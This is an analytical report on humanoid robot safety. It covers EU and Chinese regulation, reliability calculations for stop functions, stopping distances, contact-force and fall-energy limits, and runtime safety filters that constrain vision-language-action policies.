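The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by Section A, the Act's duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by Section B, most of those duties apply only through the product law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

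The Commission must now write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are harmonised AI standards for machinery, a manufacturer can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards to receive a presumption of conformity.

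The Omnibus also lets member states permit real-world trials of high-risk AI in Section B products before sale. The maker must first agree a testing plan with the authority. A humanoid maker could use such a trial to gather evidence in a working warehouse, if the country has set up a scheme.

The argument for the change is that a maker should not have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Assessing the two together also makes engineering sense, because whether a detector is fast enough depends on the robot's speed and stopping distance. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) add that the reform is meant to keep an equivalent level of protection, and that makers must still assess risks against the current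 state of the art while harmonised standards are missing.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the move in an article for Social Europe. Its example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes and leaves no record of why. ETUC argues that the move replaces clear duties with a promise. Standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement, but they cannot create a protection that the law lacks. ETUC also points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. That seems right, because the AI requirements for Section A products form part of the existing product assessment, so the move saves less than the phrase "double assessment" suggests.

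ETUC's complaint about a gap until August 2028 is weaker. The same Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for all products in Annex I to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery in Section A would not have protected workers any sooner. The delay is a loss for workers, but the move to Section B did not cause it. They will lose from the move only if the delegated acts arrive late or are weaker than the rules they replace. Nobody can judge that until the Commission publishes them. Meanwhile, as EUROGIP notes, the machinery law's general safety requirements apply in full.

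ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems like the forklift's brake. The adopted text excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A brake that detects people clearly qualifies, and even the humanoid's VLA might, since a bad arm movement could hit someone. Such systems are more likely to escape high-risk classification through a second condition, which ETUC mentions in passing: AI in a product is high-risk only if the product has to undergo third-party assessment.

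### Does a network with frozen weights count as self-evolving?

Robot makers commonly train a network before sale and then freeze its weights, the adjustable settings that training produced, so its response to a given image does not change after sale. It is unclear whether such a network has "self-evolving behaviour", because the category's wording does not specify whether the evolution must continue after sale.

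On the narrow reading, a machine-learning system is "self-evolving" only if it keeps learning in use. This is the ordinary meaning of the term, and lawmakers would not have needed both "self-evolving" and "machine learning" if all machine learning were self-evolving. An assessor can also test a frozen network repeatedly and know that the customer will receive the same one.

On the broad reading, behaviour that evolved during training counts as self-evolving even if the weights are then frozen. Freezing them does not make what the network has learned any easier to inspect. INRS, a safety institute, seems to read the phrase this way, since it explains "self-evolving behaviour" simply as "artificial intelligence". But that explanation is only a remark in brackets and has no legal force.

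Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, the broad one fits the purpose. It would be strange to require an outside assessor for a car lift but not for the network that detects whether a person is in front of a 70 kg robot. No court has ruled on the question, because the category does not apply until January 2027.

On the narrow reading, a person detector with a frozen model would avoid compulsory outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation. It would then probably not count as high-risk either, so the AI requirements due in 2028 would not apply to it. Workers could lose more protection this way than through the move to Section B.

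The humanoid's maker can avoid the dispute by treating the frozen detector as covered and paying for an outside assessment. A reviewer of the safety case would want independent scrutiny of the detector anyway. An update with new weights would need another review whether or not the frozen detector is covered.

### China and the United States

China is quickly writing standards specifically for humanoids. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists areas including capability testing, key technologies, applications and safety governance. The draft also proposes a system of unique identifiers and a common method for grading what humanoids can do. Only part of the plan concerns safety, so the number of standards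 is a poor guide to how many hazards they will cover.

The first six national standards for humanoid robots followed in October. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), one of them sets technical requirements for how robots perceive their surroundings. The GB/T prefix in its number marks it as voluntary. 新浪科技's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that the six take effect in 2027.

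Mandatory rules may come next. On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine compulsory humanoid standards, including electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, with one week for comments. According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask before intimate physical contact and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. These rules address overtrust and emotional dependence, which conventional machinery standards barely cover, and the rules matter far more in a home than in a warehouse.

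Separate guidelines from China's science ministry call for people to be able to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). This is a sensible principle of human control, but it leaves engineers to work out how to stop a balancing robot safely.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary standards such as R15.08 and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA has no standard written specifically for robots. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, the head of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, asked US policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Agility has a commercial interest in that decision, though it also has more experience than most companies of putting humanoids into warehouses.

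### Fixed rules or a reasoned argument

A prescriptive standard specifies what the maker must do, such as which stop functions to fit and how reliable they must be. Safety cases belong to a goal-based approach, which specifies only the result the maker must achieve.

The main advantage of prescriptive rules is that the maker does not decide what counts as safe enough. The committee that writes them can draw on accidents and tests from many companies, including ones a newcomer has never heard of. An inspector can check compliance with a rule without following a 200-page argument, and two robots that pass the same test are comparable. A fixed rule is also harder to dismiss when a delivery is late. This matters most with inexperienced makers, and there are many of them among the more than 100 companies in the humanoid market.

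Such rules work only for hazards that the committee understood, and committees are slow. The last two editions of ISO 10218-1 came out fourteen years apart, and the current ISO 13482 is twelve years old. Sárosi likewise found that key safety standards lag behind the technology in research on humanoids. But a rule can also be written too early. If a standard had required a particular method of falling safely in 2024, makers might now be complying with it instead of looking for a better one.

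A goal-based safety case can address a hazard as soon as someone identifies it. It also requires the maker to explain why the measures are enough for a particular robot in the aisles where it works, which a certificate does not do. This is a strong advantage for a machine whose tasks and software change. The weakness is that the maker writes the argument and wants it to succeed. A good reviewer can correct for this, but few people have reviewed a safety case for a walking robot. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work, and this limitation applies to robots too.

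For now, humanoid makers should use both standards and a safety case, with the safety case as the overall argument. Where a standard fits, the maker should follow it and justify any departure. Where none fits, the maker has to argue from its own evidence. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, is a partial compromise because it prescribes the topics a safety case must address without dictating the design. As standards committees learn how humanoids fail, they can turn more of the argument into fixed rules. Makers should have to provide a safety case in the meantime, and a good one should not excuse them from a rule that applies.

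### The two robots on the map

Suppose the warehouse owner buys the humanoid in February 2027. In the EU, the maker must show that the robot meets the Machinery Regulation, and must do so without a published standard for industrial robots that balance. If the robot uses a trained network to detect people, the maker should plan for an outside assessment of that network. The owner can borrow from R15.08 for training and site rules, and from ISO 10218-2 for fitting the robot into the workplace. The table applies these rules to the hazard log.

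| Hazard | Rules that help now | Left for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Robot falls onto a worker | General machinery law; ISO 25785-1 only as a draft | How often it falls near people, and how hard it hits them |
| Stop function fails | ISO 13849-1 grades its reliability | Whether the stop leaves the robot upright |
| Robot mistakes a crouching worker for a carton | Outside assessment of the detector, if the EU category covers it; guidance on AI in safety functions, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 | How often the detector errs in these aisles |
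| Overloaded tote | Risk assessment under ISO 12100 | Whether the robot weighs totes correctly and refuses heavy ones |
| Intruder takes control | Cybersecurity requirements in the Machinery Regulation; ISO 10218 | Whether an attacker could disable the stop or topple the robot |
| Household robot puts a blanket on a heater | General machinery law and ISO 12100, without specific measures | Nearly everything |

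The first row shows the most serious gap in the warehouse. According to The Robot Report, the IEEE study group behind Prather and Keller's report wants standards with measurable criteria for stability and for how a robot responds to a fall. Until a committee agrees on these criteria, two makers can both call their humanoids stable and mean different things.

Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* names dynamic stability, emotional influence and untrained users as risks that existing standards overlook, and the household robot presents all three. It may still look better covered on paper than the warehouse robot, because it has a published standard, ISO 13482, and the Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as workers. No published robot standard sets specific measures for the semantic hazards of open-ended instructions, such as the blanket on the heater.

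Le Fil Robotique advises buyers to define where the robot will work, what it will do and who it will meet before they talk to a maker, because the same humanoid can fall under different standards in different uses. A maker therefore cannot rely on a warehouse certificate for a robot used in a home, or use a certificate from elsewhere to fill the gap in the first row of the table. The maker needs its own figures for the robot's stopping distance, how hard it can hit someone and what happens when it falls.

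## Calculations and measurements of stopping, contact and falls

A safety function is a chain of components. In the warehouse, a sensor detects a worker, a controller commands a stop, and the motors halt the robot. Engineers have a standard method for calculating how often such a chain will fail dangerously. The method works well for machines that are harmless without power, but it covers only part of the chain for a robot that has to balance.

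### From failing parts to a performance level

Under ISO 13849-1, the PFHD of a safety function depends on four properties:

- Architecture: IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes five categories. In Categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds automatic tests, but a fault can still go unnoticed between them. Categories 3 and 4 keep working after any single fault, usually because they have two channels, and Category 4 also copes with undetected faults that build up.
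- Failure times: The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) is the average time before a part fails in a way that impairs the function.
- Diagnostic coverage: This is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect. Keyence's *PL Parameters* gives the grades as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.
- Common-cause resistance: Designers score their protection against events that could disable both channels at once, such as a voltage surge, and need at least 65 points.

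Some parts wear out with use, such as contactors, the heavy-duty switches that connect a motor to its power supply or cut it off. A contactor's B10D value is the number of switching cycles by which 10% of such contactors have failed dangerously. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFHD, converts this value into a mean time to dangerous failure with the formula MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n), where n is the number of cycles a year. A contactor with a B10D of one million that switches 80,000 times a year has an MTTFD of 125 years. The owner must still replace it after 12.5 years, when it reaches a million cycles, because the formula does not hold once heavy wear sets in.

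The method treats failure rates as constant, so the dangerous failure rate is one divided by the MTTFD. Except in Category 4, engineers may not claim an MTTFD above 100 years for a channel. At 100 years, a single untested channel has a dangerous failure rate of 1 / (100 × 8,760) = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

With a second identical channel, the failure rate is about 25 times lower than with one, assuming that the tests detect 90% of dangerous faults, the system stays in service for 20 years (about 175,000 hours), and 2% of failures disable both channels at once. These common-cause failures contribute 0.02 × 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The system also fails if one channel has an undetected fault and the other then breaks, which adds roughly 0.1 × (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × 175,000 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. The total is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, half of it from common causes.

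The component maker IDEC lists the PFHD range for each performance level. The last column converts the worst value in each range into years of continuous operation.

| PL | PFHD (per hour) | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

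The single channel therefore reaches PL c and the double channel PL e. Prather and Keller report that ISO 10218 typically requires PL d for the highest-risk safety functions of industrial robots. If 20 robots each work 4,000 hours a year with a stop function at the worst end of PL d, there will be about one dangerous failure of that function every 12.5 years across the fleet. The failure hurts someone only if a person needs the stop before it is repaired.

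PFHD covers only random hardware failures. ISO excludes systematic failures, such as design errors, which engineers have to control through careful design and testing. IFA warns that even excellent failure figures are no help if the designers have overlooked something fundamental.

### Where the calculation stops for a humanoid

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell to find out which part of a humanoid's stop function engineers cannot yet certify. A Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with about half the mass of the example robot, carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 m by 1.5 m space. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends the robot a wireless stop command. The robot must then stand still until an operator resets the system.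 It also stops if no valid message arrives before a watchdog timer runs out.

For comparison, the team used a published Siemens emergency-stop circuit for conventional machines. Its detection part, the stop button and its wiring, has a PFHD of 0.91 × 10⁻⁹. The safety controller adds 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, and two monitored contactors that cut the motor power add 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour is slightly better than the range IDEC prints for PL e. These figures are inexact, because they depend on the calculation standard used. Under a related standard, IEC 62061, the same contactors have a PFHD of 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times higher.

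The G1 cell has no contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. Instead, a receiver on the robot's computer passes the stop command to Unitree's own balance software. The fail-passive gap is at this step. Nobody has established a failure rate or diagnostic coverage for it, so neither the step nor the whole chain has a PFHD, however good the light curtain and controller are. The team also ran a standard industrial control program on the robot to receive the command. This made the interface easier to assess but did not close the gap, because the computer is not safety-rated hardware.

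IFA explains that a conventional calculation can often leave out the motors, because a motor that stops working does no damage if the machine is harmless without power. The exception is a vertical axis, such as a lift that could drop its load, where designers have to add a brake or similar protection. A humanoid's legs also hold up a load, but brakes don't solve the problem because a robot with locked joints can still topple. Its motors, battery, tilt sensors and balance software are therefore all part of the safety function.

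IFA also notes that designers may define separate safety functions for when power is available and when it is not. This seems sensible for humanoids. One function would bring the robot to a balanced stand while it has power, and the other would let it collapse as gently as its mechanics allow when it has none. The maker would need evidence for both functions.

### What kind of stop this is

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories, which are unrelated to the architecture categories. Stop Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Stop Category 1 uses power to stop the machine, then cuts the power. Stop Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine stops.

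Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to Stop Category 1, but Stop Category 2 seems closer, since the robot needs power to stay standing. The difference matters because machinery standards accept only Stop Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

A humanoid could achieve a true Stop Category 1 by sitting or kneeling before it cuts the power, and Agility's Digit 5 already sits down near people. The robot would still need working balance control until it reached the floor or a seat. Designers could also give the arms a separate power circuit with contactors. An emergency stop could then disable an arm that has trapped someone while the legs keep balancing, and engineers could calculate the PFHD of that stop function. The designer would have to check that the limp arms and a dropped tote don't topple the robot.

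### How long the robot takes to stop

A walking robot may have to finish its step before it can stop, whereas a fixed arm can start braking at any moment. Engineers can estimate where the robot must place its foot to come to rest, called the capture point, with a simple model that treats the robot as a point mass balanced on a leg. The capture point lies v × √(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². For the example robot at 1 m/s, this is 1 × √(0.9/9.81), or about 0.3 m. If the stop command arrives while the robot has one foot in the air, it has to place that foot about 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass before it can stand still.

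Ding and colleagues therefore argue that engineers must use the stopping time from the worst moment in the stride. They also point out that a harder stop is not always safer, because too abrupt a halt can push the robot beyond what its balance control can correct. Their timing figures, from data sheets, settings and measurements, are as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
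| Safety input registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless command arrives | 30–39 ms; up to 192 ms before the watchdog reacts |
| Robot's computer processes the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stand | 300–1,000 ms |

The team puts the worst case at about 1.1 s, but the upper values add up to 1.27 s. They got the lower figure by assuming that the wireless command takes no more than 39 ms, but the watchdog allows up to 192 ms before the robot reacts to a lost signal. A safety calculation should use 1.27 s. About 80% of that time passes inside the robot, in the part of the chain that nobody can yet certify.

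The team also interrupted communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the network cable or stopping the safety controller, with three trials of each. The robot reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 s every time and never toppled. This is encouraging, but twelve trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, and the robot was carrying a small cube rather than a 10 kg tote. Ding and colleagues have not yet published a curve of stopping distance against speed or figures on false alarms.

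A humanoid must also stay balanced once it is standing, because it can fall minutes later if a sensor drops out or someone bumps into it. Interim measures include limiting its walking speed and physically protecting people from a falling robot. A runtime monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely may also help, but it does not provide a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD).

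### How far away a person must be

ISO 13855 gives a formula for placing a light curtain or similar device so that the machine stops before a person reaches it. Ding and colleagues use the form S = K × T + C, where S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard, K is the person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time, and C is extra distance for a hand that reaches through the curtain before the curtain detects it.

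For a walking person, K is 1.6 m/s. If the light curtain detects objects 30 mm across, C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. With the 1.27 s stopping time, S = 1.6 × 1.27 + 0.128, or about 2.2 m.

This calculation assumes the hazard stays still, but a humanoid may be walking toward the person. The 2024 edition adds a term for the hazard's movement, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains. At 1 m/s, the robot could cover up to 1.27 m before it stops, which increases the required distance to about 3.4 m. If measurements show that it slows evenly over the last second, it covers only 0.77 m, and 2.9 m is enough.

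The robot could also fall at the end of its stop. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration rather than a rule, a fall zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. Adding the 1.63 m average height of current models gives a total of about 5 m. They also suggest that a robot near a person should adopt a posture from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power.

A worker walking down a warehouse aisle would make the robot stop when they came within 5 m of it, and would have to enter its fall zone to get past. The owner could close each aisle to people while the robot is in it, but the robot would then no longer share its workspace with them. If the aisles stay open, the safety case cannot rely on distance alone and also has to show what happens when the robot touches or falls onto someone.

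ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, applies only to people aged 14 and over. It does not cover running, jumping or falling toward a machine, or risks from gravity falls. A warehouse owner can keep children out and ban running, but the standard's formula offers little protection to a toddler in a home.

Pilz says that engineers measuring T use the highest of ten results. This is reasonable for a press that stops in much the same way each time. But if the worst moment to stop a humanoid occupies 10% of its stride, ten stops at random moments would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing it. Testers should trigger stops at each phase of the stride, with and without a tote.

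### Limits on force and pressure

Some collaborative arms are allowed to touch people if the force and pressure stay below set limits. ISO published these limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 and included them in the 2025 revision of ISO 10218. The pressure limits draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The pressure limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which normally comes well before injury.

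The chest limit is 140 N when the robot clamps a person and 280 N for a brief impact from which the person can move away. The specification gives no permitted value for brief impacts to the face or skull. To check a robot, testers drive it into a device with a spring and a rubber pad that imitate the stiffness of the relevant body part. A sensor records the force, and pressure-sensitive film shows how it spreads over the surface.

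The specification also includes a simple model that converts a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, so the peak force is F = v × √(μk). Here v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part, m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). For the chest, the model uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m.

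For the 70 kg example robot, μ is 25.5 kg and the force at 1 m/s is about 800 N, nearly three times the 280 N limit for a brief impact. The robot would have to slow to 0.35 m/s near people to stay below that limit. This calculation treats the robot as a rigid block, which probably overstates the force because its joints would give a little. But if the worker's back is against a rack, the chest cannot move away and the force rises to about 1,320 N. The allowed speed then drops to about 0.2 m/s, and the robot must quickly back off to bring the force below the clamping limit.

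A fixed arm can easily back off from a worker, but a humanoid has to shift its weight or take a step. If the humanoid loses power while leaning on the worker, much of its weight stays on them. Prather and Keller say that acceptable contact limits for humanoids are "completely unknown", because the existing methods assume a single arm on a stable base. Those methods don't account for how a falling or stumbling body spreads its energy over several points of contact.

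The maker can still measure on a bench how hard the robot's hands, elbows and tote strike at each permitted speed. These results do not depend on the task the VLA was performing, and they support a claim about ordinary bumps from a robot that stays upright.

### What happens when the robot falls

The example robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. If a fall leaves it 0.15 m above the floor, it has dropped 0.75 m and the robot has lost 70 × 9.81 × 0.75, or about 515 J, of potential energy. By comparison, the robot's kinetic energy when it walks at 1 m/s is 35 J. If the robot toppled like a uniform rigid post 1.7 m tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7.1 m/s.

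The chest limit of 280 N corresponds to about 1.6 J of energy in the model. A fall releases more than 300 times as much. Most of this would go into the floor and the robot's joints, but if 1% went into a worker's chest, it would be about three times the 1.6 J limit. A fall onto a person therefore cannot meet limits based on the onset of pain, so the safety case has to show that such falls are rare and, when they happen, unlikely to cause serious injury.

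Several groups have studied how to make falls less damaging. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared ways for a G1 to fall.

 

When the robot's joints went limp, it had the highest accelerations and joint forces, and its impacts peaked above 400 N. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that limp joints gave the worst results on all three of its damage measures. It also found that a policy without special training for falls produced higher contact forces than holding a default pose, so a robot that keeps trying to balance until it hits the floor can do more damage than one that holds a fixed pose.

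*SafeFall* (2025) simulated more than 5,000 falls at speeds of up to 4 m/s. A robot trained for falls had 68% lower peak contact force and 78% lower peak joint torque than one that kept running its walking policy until impact. It reduced these loads by rotating its body and extending an arm to absorb energy and protect its head and hands.

Padding is another approach. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), a PM01 humanoid with soft protectors fell more than thirty times in a row without visible damage, in tests that included slips, power loss and obstacles. The protectors reduced the median impact pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 MPa. The limit for a brief impact on a person's breastbone is 2.4 MPa. These figures are not directly comparable, because a person's body is softer than a hard floor, but they give little reason to think that padding alone would make a fall onto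 a person painless.

All four studies measure loads or damage on the robot, and a fall that protects the robot may still injure a person. For example, an outstretched arm that shields the robot's head could strike a worker standing beside it. Dropping humanoids onto crash-test dummies and measuring the loads on the dummies' heads and chests would be the most useful next experiment. Until someone does this, a maker can use the existing results to show that a controlled fall is gentler on the robot than a limp one, but not that it is safe for a person underneath.

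A controlled fall also needs power, which the robot may have lost. A small backup battery could supply the joints for the second or two that a fall takes. Designers can also short-circuit the motor windings when power fails, so that the motors resist movement without any supply and the joints give way slowly instead of going limp. Unlike balance control, short-circuiting the windings is a fail-passive measure that engineers can test on a bench.

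### The case for light, soft robots

ISO 12100 puts inherently safe design ahead of sensors and software. The company 1X has taken this approach with its home humanoid, NEO, which weighed about 30 kg at its launch in 2025 and has a soft covering and tendon-driven joints. Of the companies Prather and Keller surveyed, only 1X and Clone do not cover their humanoids in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

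This approach is attractive mainly because a robot's mass and softness do not depend on its software and stay the same after an update. They still protect people when a detector misses someone, the VLA misunderstands an instruction or an intruder takes control. They also apply to every task, including unforeseen ones, which suits a general-purpose robot. The evidence is simple to gather, since an assessor can weigh the robot and measure how far its covering compresses.

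The contact model gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. The table assumes a brief impact to the chest and a soft cover with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m.

| Robot | Force at 1 m/s | Speed that keeps the force below 280 N |
|---|---|---|
| 70 kg, hard shell | 800 N | 0.35 m/s |
| 30 kg, hard shell | 655 N | 0.43 m/s |
| 70 kg, soft cover | 430 N | 0.66 m/s |
| 30 kg, soft cover | 350 N | 0.80 m/s |

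A soft cover reduces the contact force more than reducing the robot's mass does, but it must be thick enough to compress by 28 mm. Mass matters more in a fall, because the energy is proportional to it. A 30 kg robot with the same drop of 0.75 m releases about 220 J instead of 515 J, which is still about 140 times the energy corresponding to the chest limit.

Payload weakens the argument. A 10 kg tote has a third of the mass of a 30 kg robot, so it disturbs that robot's balance more than a 70 kg robot's. The tote also sits in front of the soft cover, so its hard edge is likely to hit a worker first. A robot that can lift 25 kg can also exert at least 245 N, well above the 140 N clamping limit for the chest. Software can limit the force for each task, but safety then depends on software again.

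Softness doesn't help much with dangerous objects either. If a robot presses a knife against someone with 10 N over an area of 1 mm², the pressure is 10 MPa, about four times the brief-impact limit for the breastbone. A pan of boiling water can burn a child even if the robot never touches the child. The maker therefore needs to restrict what the robot may carry, and the robot has to recognise dangerous objects reliably.

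A home robot is hardest to make safe around small children. The contact limits are based on adults, so a maker cannot assume that they protect a toddler, whose head may be level with the robot's hands. Even a 30 kg robot weighs more than twice as much as a typical two-year-old and could trap one if it fell. If the 30 kg robot falls down a flight of stairs 2.5 m high, it releases about 735 J, more than the 70 kg robot does when it falls on a level floor. A home safety case should therefore require the robot to stay off stairs and away from small children unless the maker has much better evidence about falls.

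Lower mass and a softer surface make almost every accident less severe and reduce how much safety relies on sensors and software. But they cannot replace the other measures, and anyone who calls a soft robot "inherently safe" needs to specify which hazard they mean.

Inherently safe design for the warehouse also includes considering whether the robot needs legs. The operating domain allows only level floors, so a wide, heavy wheeled base could carry the same arms and stay upright without power. This would remove most of the fall hazard and allow a conventional emergency stop. An owner who still wants legs, perhaps to use the same robot on stairs elsewhere, should give the reason in the safety case.

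If the robot keeps its legs, the owner can limit its speed to 0.35 m/s near workers, fit a soft cover to its front and use totes with padded edges. The speed limit protects workers only if the robot detects them in time and its controller enforces the limit whatever movement the VLA outputs.

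## Mathematical guarantees from safety layers

Engineers cannot verify a VLA the way they verify a stop circuit. To enforce a limit on the robot's movements, they can put a much smaller program between the VLA and the motor controllers and verify that instead. Every command goes through this safety layer, which passes it on, alters it or replaces it.

### The argument for checking commands

The arrangement, generally called runtime assurance, is older than VLAs. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave the region from which a simple, proven controller can still recover. The simple controller then takes over. Other designs have a "doer" that produces commands, a "checker" that can veto them and a fallback that brings the machine to a safe state.

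Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why safety layers suit trained networks, which assessors can neither test exhaustively nor fully understand. Checking commands during operation is easier, because the layer has to handle only the situation the robot is actually in.

For the warehouse humanoid, the argument needs four premises:

- A robot that obeys the layer's rule will not injure a worker.
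- The layer applies the rule correctly.
- The layer is independent, so whatever makes the policy fail does not also disable the layer.
- The layer can always act in time, which means that a safe command exists and the robot can carry it out.

If all four hold, the safety case does not have to state how reliable the policy is, so the maker could retrain the VLA every week without revising this branch of the argument.

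Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a system that comes close is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Because this guard uses no machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby call the aircraft "assuredly guarded". They call a self-driving car "unassuredly guarded" if its guard needs a trained network to find pedestrians. The humanoid could be either, depending on how its safety layer detects people.

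### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a definition of safety into a limit on each command. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The layer permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, it can shrink no faster than h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

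If h is the distance between the robot and a worker minus 1 m, and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may close the distance at no more than 0.5 × (distance − 1) metres per second. At 3 m this is 1 m/s, the example robot's top speed, so the limit has no effect further away. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 2 m, 0.25 m/s at 1.5 m, and zero at 1 m.

If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s toward the worker at 2 m, the layer reduces the command to 0.5 m/s. It passes a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged, as well as a sidestep that brings the robot no closer. An arm has several joints and many points that could hit something, so in each cycle the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the condition at every guarded point. Engineers call such a layer a safety filter.

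A cluttered scene needs a more complicated h. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) map occupied space with cameras and laser scanners, then compute h by solving Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, over the free space. This h is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive between obstacles, and their computer recalculates it 40 times a second.

### Reachability and predictive filters

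Reachability analysis works backward from a collision to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it, and the filter intervenes only at the edge of that set. A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop, so to stop 1 m from a stationary worker, it must start braking at 1.5 m. The barrier function above starts slowing it at 3 m.

This precision requires a lot of computation. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, such as distance and speed, but a trillion for six, and a humanoid has dozens of variables. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *SHIELD* that the computation is often prohibitive for two-legged robots and relies heavily on an accurate model of their motion.

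Before passing a command, a predictive filter simulates the next second or so to check that a known manoeuvre, such as finishing the step and standing still, would still lead to a safe state after the command. If not, it blocks the command and starts the manoeuvre at once. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) combines prediction with a barrier function to steer robots around moving obstacles. The method suits walking because it can account for a foot in the air, but it needs more computation per cycle and a forecast of where the worker will go. For the warehouse, a barrier on walking speed plus a predictive check that the robot can stop safely looks more practical than a full reachability analysis.

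### What the filters achieved

Most of the evidence on VLAs comes from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does tabletop tasks with an obstacle in the way. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *VLSA*, together with a filter that protected only the end of the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues extended protection to the whole arm and whatever it holds. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm and made the obstacles move. Both used the VLA π0.5 and did not retrain it for safety.

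In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) put a filter on a Unitree G1 that a person steered through a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two neighbouring wall switches without touching the other.

| Test | Runs | Unwanted contact, without → with filter | Task completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulated arm | 1,600 each way | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
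| Agarwal, simulated arm, six hazard conditions | 3,744 each way | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 16 each way | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 |
| Liu and colleagues, simulated G1 | 9 each way | 4 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| Liu and colleagues, real G1 | 12, all with filter | 0 | 10 |

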